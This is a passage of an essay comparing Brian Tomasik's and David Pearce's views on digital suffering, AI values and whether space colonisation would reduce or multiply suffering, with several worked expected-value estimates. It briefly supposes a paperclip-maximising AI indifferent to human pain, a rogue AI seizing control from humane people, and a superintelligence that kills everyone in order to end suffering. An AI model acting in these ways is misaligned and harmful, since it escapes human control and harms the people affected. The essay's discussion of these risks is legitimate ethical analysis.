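Neither input is Tomasik's estimate. With the same million-to-one ratio, the digital side would be larger at any probability above one in a million. Pearce would need to be extremely confident in his theory to reject the argument on probability alone.

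One objection is that tiny probabilities shouldn't dominate our decisions just because they are multiplied by huge numbers. For example, Tomasik gives even an electron a very small moral weight, and the universe has roughly 10^80 electrons. If each counted for only 10^-36 of a person, together they would count for as much as 10^44 people, and human and animal suffering would matter very little by comparison.

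Tomasik told Open Philanthropy that he finds it unappealing that suffering in fundamental physics could dominate his moral concerns. He uses something like Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary method", which gives different moral theories a share of influence and looks for a compromise between them, so that the theory with the biggest numbers doesn't automatically win. This is a sensible way to keep concern for electrons from dominating, but it isn't a good reason to ignore computers, because 1% is not a tiny probability and most of the surveyed experts would consider it far too low.

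The more serious objection is that large stakes don't show that we can affect the outcome. Suppose that a campaign about digital minds would prevent one billionth of digital suffering, while the same money spent on biotechnology would prevent one ten-thousandth of biological suffering. If suffering is proportional to the totals above, the expected benefits are:

- Digital: 10,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.00001
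- Biological: 1 × 0.0001 = 0.0001

The biological project now does ten times as much good, even though its stakes are 10,000 times smaller. These fractions are also invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Tomasik's argument therefore shows that digital minds deserve attention, but not that working on them is the best use of effort.

### Would intelligent machines care?

Tomasik says that if advanced machines care enough about suffering, they can work out the details of reducing machine suffering themselves, but he considers it "somewhat unlikely" that they will care enough.

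Pearce is a moral realist, which means he thinks some things are good or bad as a matter of fact. He told the Future of Life Institute that a person's agony is as objective a feature of the world as the mass of an electron, and that being bad is part of what agony is. He thinks a psychopath who doesn't care about a victim's pain doesn't fully understand it, and that anyone who could share the victim's experience would see why it was bad.

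Tomasik is a moral anti-realist. He thinks moral claims ultimately express what people care about, and that no moral facts exist beyond this. He said that if an objective moral truth required him to torture squirrels, he would ignore it.

They discussed these views using the example of people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a version of what they see happening to others. Pearce said that such a person couldn't enjoy watching someone stub a toe. Tomasik replied that this depends on how the brain is wired. If one person's pain signals fed into another person's pleasure system, the second person would call the experience good. Pearce would say that the second person had failed to perceive the pain accurately, and Tomasik suspected that they were partly arguing about definitions. If "understanding" pain includes wanting it to stop, then by definition nobody can understand it and not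 care.

Neither Pearce nor Tomasik thinks that intelligence in a digital machine guarantees compassion. Pearce calls digital machines "invincibly ignorant" of why suffering is bad, because they can't feel anything. Tomasik thinks a machine could have a sophisticated model of human pain without being moved by it. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could predict exactly what would hurt us and treat that as just another fact.

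Tomasik and Pearce differ more about intelligent beings that can feel. In the Pearce and Joy interview, Pearce says that objective value conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He expects our enhanced descendants to make experience below hedonic zero impossible. But humans already know what agony is like, and we still run slaughterhouses. Pearce attributes this to evolution, which stops us from fully taking in other creatures' perspectives. His hope therefore depends on our descendants overcoming that limitation, and greater intelligence alone might not be enough.

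Insentient machines could also do great good or harm. Pearce thinks such a machine could fill the universe with matter arranged for pure bliss or pure misery without understanding what it had done. He even expects AI to produce more convincing arguments for abolishing suffering than he can, but someone still has to give these machines the right goals.

### Who decides what AI wants?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on the points where they would agree. Tomasik considers this a reasonable target for the sake of cooperation. He doubts that people would agree on everything, since their conclusions could depend on accidents such as which moral theory they encountered first. He would also prefer his own values to humanity's, some of which he finds "truly abhorrent".

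Tomasik doesn't expect philosophers to determine AI's values. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that "90 some percent" of the outcome would depend on ordinary economic and political forces. People who care about AI's values could make "tweaks around the edges", but their share of influence would probably shrink as AI became more powerful and more parties took an interest. The host, Lucas Perry, was more optimistic and suggested that a small organisation might end up in control. Tomasik replied that a government or large corporation was more likely, and that outsiders would probably have little influence over it.

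The figure is a guess made in conversation, but it weakens the case for Tomasik's priorities as well as Pearce's. If powerful interests will decide nearly everything, campaigning for better values faces much the same obstacle as campaigning to re-engineer nature. Tomasik has to hope that a slight improvement to a vast future is worth more than a larger improvement to a small one.

Recent reporting gives his pessimism some support. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), staff at leading AI companies say they fear that executives will choose profits over safety, although Anthropic says it may hold back even when that is costly. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) argues that better control wouldn't be enough, because AI aligned with current values could make society's moral blind spots permanent. One of its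 examples is an AI that expands factory farming.

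## Would expansion into space reduce suffering or multiply it?

Whoever controls advanced AI will probably control any expansion beyond Earth. Pearce has long imagined using that expansion to help animals on other planets, but Tomasik expects it to create far more suffering than it relieves. For that reason, Tomasik says in his essay on Pearce's programme, futures in which machines colonise space matter more than futures in which civilisation collapses and biological life continues.

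### Cosmic rescue missions

Pearce's phrase "cosmic rescue missions" refers to sending probes to relieve suffering on other planets. He discusses the idea at length in HedWeb's *Objections*, a set of replies to critics of *The Hedonistic Imperative*. The probes would be robots that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. Researchers had already studied such machines as a way to explore or colonise the galaxy, and Pearce suggested using them for a "mercy mission" instead. He estimated that covering our galaxy's 400 billion stars would take millions or tens of millions of years.

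Almost everyone would rescue a drowning toddler, even though nobody can know what the child will grow up to do. Pearce thinks the same duty applies to any suffering creature we can reach. Astronomers have found no sign of other advanced civilisations, so he tentatively concludes that nobody else will help. In the online discussion *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, he calls it a tragedy that no rescue mission ever reached Earth, where it could have prevented 540 million years of suffering.

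Pearce also gives reasons to think that alien animals, if they exist, would suffer much as ours do. Early life probably has to be based on carbon and liquid water. Once life has many cells and a nervous system, pleasure and pain are an efficient way to guide behaviour, so natural selection would probably favour them. If life elsewhere evolves similarly, the genetic methods he proposes for Earth might work there too. He admits that this is "a lot of ifs".

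### Tomasik's objections

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated 2019), Tomasik calls the rescue missions "a nice idea" but doesn't expect them to help much, because we have found no extraterrestrial life and, if it exists, most of it is probably like bacteria or plants. He thinks consciousness is moderately likely to arise in intelligent civilisations, because it seems useful for planning, but those civilisations wouldn't necessarily need rescuing.

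He also doubts that people would support the missions, because environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone and others wouldn't want to spend the energy unless they planned to mine the planets anyway. Pearce's plans for wildlife on Earth face the same political problem, though nobody has ever seen the victims that the space missions would help.

Spreading life to other planets would be easier than relieving suffering there. A rescue probe has to find suffering creatures, understand their biology and re-engineer their ecosystem, whereas a capsule of microbes only has to land somewhere suitable. More planets may be able to support life than already have it. We also know that life from Earth can produce animals that suffer.

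The last point is weaker for microbes than for animals. Pearce notes that complex life took billions of years to evolve on Earth and may have needed a series of lucky accidents. If so, most planets seeded with bacteria would never produce anything that could suffer. Making a planet habitable and stocking it with animals would remove the need for those accidents, but Tomasik cites estimates that this would take at least thousands of years. He expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years, and it wouldn't need habitable planets. So wildlife in space is probably a smaller danger than what computers might do there.

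### Simulations and suffering subroutines

Tomasik's larger worries depend on computers being able to suffer, which Pearce denies. A civilisation with enormous computing power might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what aliens are like. Scientists might simulate organisms that never existed. An accurate simulation of nature would include a great many painful early deaths. Other people might simulate nature because they find it beautiful, or keep simulated pets.

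War is another possible reason. Game-playing programs choose a move by simulating many ways the game could continue. Rival AIs might plan for conflict in a similar way, and they might need detailed simulations of battles to predict the results accurately. The amount of suffering would depend on how detailed the simulations had to be, and a general who only wants to know which side will win may not need to simulate what each soldier feels.

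"Suffering subroutines" would be parts of a larger program that don't represent a creature but work enough like the brain's pain systems to count as suffering. Tomasik's main example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. An advanced AI might run huge numbers of such programs because they are useful, and its owners might not care whether they suffer.

Someone who agrees that computers can suffer could still doubt that these programs do. Adding the same amount to every score can leave a learner's choices unchanged, so it isn't clear where hedonic zero, the point between suffering and pleasure, would be in such a system. Engineers might also be able to run the same tools on gradients of bliss, which are differing degrees of happiness.

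Settlers in space would have to want to reduce suffering, or at least lose nothing by doing so. In a comment on *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020), Kaj Sotala, who has written about s-risks, quotes an argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because it is a cheap way to produce meat, and a cheaper method without animals could end the practice. Sotala also cites Nick Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy digital workers might be more productive than happy ones. The pursuit of efficiency could therefore reduce suffering or increase it, and nobody yet knows which.

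### The energy argument

Tomasik expects expansion to increase total suffering even under assumptions that strongly favour Pearce, namely that every planet within reach contains suffering animals and that our descendants are committed to helping them. He reasons that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more of it could run vastly more computation than biology does now.

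The Sun shows how large the difference is. It radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which the Earth absorbs about 1.7 × 10^17:

(3.8 × 10^26) ÷ (1.7 × 10^17) ≈ 2.2 billion.

If a civilisation used 1% of the Sun's output for computing, it would have about 22 million times the energy that the Earth absorbs. Suppose it also ended all suffering on Earth, and that suffering rises in proportion to energy. Its computers would then create as much suffering as it had ended if they produced only one 22-millionth as much per unit of energy as there is on Earth today.

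Nobody knows whether suffering would rise in proportion to energy. The argument also assumes that the amount of suffering in computers is unrelated to the civilisation's values, which is doubtful. People who cared enough to rescue alien animals would probably try to keep suffering out of their own machines, and might reduce it to almost nothing.

But they would try only if they thought machines could suffer. A civilisation that accepted Pearce's theory of mind would see no reason to limit its computing. If the theory were wrong, that civilisation could rescue animals on thousands of planets while creating far more suffering in its computers.

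### The 70% estimate

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This is a judgement, not a measured or modelled result. A table of his views in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* gives 72%, but he describes most of the numbers there as quick intuitive guesses, so the difference between the two figures is not meaningful.

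Tomasik thinks expansion into space could instead reduce suffering, partly because of discoveries that nobody can foresee. For example, our descendants might learn that some ordinary physical processes involve suffering and find a way to change them. He gives perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would adopt the view that much of the universe contains this kind of suffering. Most such discoveries could be used to either increase or reduce suffering, but he thinks people would support using this one to reduce it if that required little sacrifice.

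The estimate also leaves out happiness. A future with a trillion wonderful lives and a million terrible ones might contain more suffering than Earth does today, and would count as a bad result on Tomasik's measure. Sotala gives a similar example of a mild s-risk, in which humanity settles most of the galaxy and each world has about as much suffering as Earth. Total suffering would be astronomical, even if most people on every world were glad to be alive.

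So an optimist can agree with Tomasik's claim. In *My beliefs*, Pablo Stafforini (2015) answered the same questions as his friend Tomasik, including whether colonising space would cause "net suffering". Tomasik put the probability at 71% and Stafforini put it at 1%. Stafforini, a classical utilitarian who counts happiness as well as suffering, had taken the question to mean whether suffering would exceed happiness. He thought this was very unlikely, because the people shaping the future would strongly prefer happiness. He said he would give 99% if Tomasik only meant that there would be more suffering than before.

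Stafforini was therefore more confident of Tomasik's claim than Tomasik was. In September 2020, he wrote in a comment on Dickens's post that he no longer endorsed either figure. That November, he raised the 1% to 10% in *My beliefs, updated*. Tomasik also commented on Dickens's post, and put the chance of more suffering than happiness at slightly below 50%. He pointed out that a few powerful people have often ruled over many powerless ones, and that people might ignore most future minds, as they now ignore most animals.

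So there is still a factual disagreement about the balance of happiness and suffering, but it is much smaller than the gap between 71% and 1% suggests. The rest of the gap came from the wording of the question.

### What if aliens would do worse?

Someone who wants less suffering might still support expansion into space to get there before a crueller civilisation does. Tomasik thinks humans may be kinder than the average civilisation. He works through the argument with made-up scores of -0.5 for humane colonisation from Earth and -1 for colonisation by anyone else. The comparison also depends on P, the chance that aliens will colonise our region of space if we don't.

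If we colonise, the score is -0.5, and if we stay at home, the expected score is -1 × P, so colonising is better only if P is greater than 0.5.

This assumes that humane people stay in control. Tomasik next supposes a 50% chance that value drift or a rogue AI takes control away from them, in which case Earth's colonisation is as bad as anyone else's. The expected score for colonising becomes:

(0.5 × -1) + (0.5 × -0.5) = -0.75.

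Now P has to be greater than 0.75. Tomasik finds it hard to justify such a high probability when we have seen no sign of aliens, although he mentions an argument that P could be quite high.

The result depends heavily on the score for humane colonisation. If humane colonisers caused no suffering at all, P would still have to exceed 0.5, because they might lose control. If they relieved half a unit of suffering, scoring +0.5, P would only have to exceed 0.25. But if they scored -1.2, P would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible. That last case is plausible. Tomasik notes that humans would tend to create minds like their own, which may be more capable of what we recognise as suffering than the minds aliens would create.

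He also considers the possibility that aliens are just as likely as we are to lose control to a rogue AI. Keeping the 50% chance, and letting R be the amount of suffering such an AI causes, colonising is better only if:

P > (R + 0.5) ÷ (R + 1).

P has to exceed 0.5 if R is 0, 0.75 if R is 1, and 0.95 if R is 9. As rogue AI gets worse, the difference between humane people and aliens matters less, and the chance that nobody will colonise matters more. Tomasik thinks an AI with a pointless goal could still do harm, since it might run experiments on sentient creatures and use sentient robots as workers.

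Nobody has a good estimate of P. Tomasik's table gives a 67% chance that we see no aliens because planets like Earth are rare, while Stafforini's 2020 table gives this explanation only 10%. Even if Stafforini is right, P could be low, because civilisations might be common but rarely survive long enough to spread. Effective Altruism's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* adds two possible replacements for us besides aliens: uncontrolled AI from Earth and a later civilisation descended from other animals. These possibilities strengthen the case for humane expansion if the alternative is human extinction, but matter less if humanity would survive and choose to stay at home.

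Pearce also suspects that life is rare. If he is right, there may be few animals to rescue and few rivals to get ahead of, which would make both arguments for expansion much weaker.

### Pearce's concession and his London talk

As early as 2018, Pearce told the Future of Life Institute that humanity should solve its problems on Earth and in the solar system and "at least wait a few centuries" before going further, because we don't yet understand reality or value well enough. Tomasik replied that expansion would be hard to stop. He said almost everybody wishes nobody had developed nuclear weapons, but people developed them anyway.

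Pearce said he feared Tomasik might be right. He said he used to imagine rescue missions, but now thought humans or their successors would more likely go into space and create more suffering. In his more optimistic moments, he still expected suffering to end altogether within a few centuries.

A delay would help only if the people deciding later were wiser or kinder. Tomasik makes a similar point about the argument that humanity should survive so it can decide about space once it knows more. Effective Altruism's essay also gives this argument little weight, because indifferent or malicious agents are likely to make the decisions in the worst futures.

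Pearce returned to the subject of rescue missions in a talk at University College London in May 2025. In his posts on HedWeb, he wrote that he still leaned towards thinking life was rare, but that the talk would assume he was wrong. He thought biological humans almost certainly couldn't make the journeys, so only AI from Earth could carry out the missions. He also warned that people who deny digital suffering, including himself, need to make sure they aren't making "a morally catastrophic error".

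In his slides *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, Pearce (2025) asks whether the AI should "retire" the suffering life it finds or reprogram it. He rules out retirement as politically unacceptable. He also asks how an AI that feels nothing could tell which creatures are sentient. On HedWeb he says a sound theory of consciousness would make this possible and that he may have one, but it is untested. If the theory is wrong, the probes could pass by creatures in agony. The computers running the mission might suffer too, and neither the probes nor the people who sent them would notice.

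The slides cover how a rescue might work but don't answer Pearce's own fear from 2018 that expansion would create more suffering than it relieved. He gave more attention to what could go wrong in a February 2026 talk, *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (Pearce, 2026). In it, he calls his view of digital minds a "conjecture", warns that a superintelligence devoted to abolishing suffering might kill everyone, and proposes writing the sanctity of all sentient life into both law and computer code.

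### Bargaining over expansion

Despite his estimate, Tomasik doesn't want people who care about suffering to fight expansion. He thinks somebody will continue it unless others take extreme measures. He also thinks the people who develop the technology will tend to be those who most want to use it, and that they will end up with most of the power. He would rather offer a deal in which people who want to reduce suffering accept expansion and its supporters agree to stronger safeguards against suffering.

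Cooperating could be better than trying to stop expansion, even for someone who expects expansion to be terrible. With invented numbers, a campaign with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping expansion would prevent 0.1% of the expected suffering. A deal with a 1 in 10 chance of reducing that suffering by a fifth would prevent 2%, or 20 times as much. Cooperation also avoids blocking expansion if it would in fact reduce suffering, which Tomasik thinks is roughly 30% likely.

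Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can gain by betraying the other once, but both do better if they keep cooperating. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to betray. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers shouldn't be the first to turn hostile, although they could temporarily stop cooperating if the other side ignored their concerns.

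The comparison works best when both sides have something to offer, and suffering reducers are a small group. Tomasik suggests they could start with modest deals. For example, if one group is funding expansion and another is funding opposition to it, both could instead give the money to a project they agree on. Any agreement would also have to last through changes in who holds power, which is difficult if humane people have only a 50% chance of staying in control.

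Tomasik also worries that hostility would give suffering reducers a bad name. If expansion happens anyway, he wants its supporters to be willing to listen when asked not to take wildlife with them or run simulations or subroutines that suffer.
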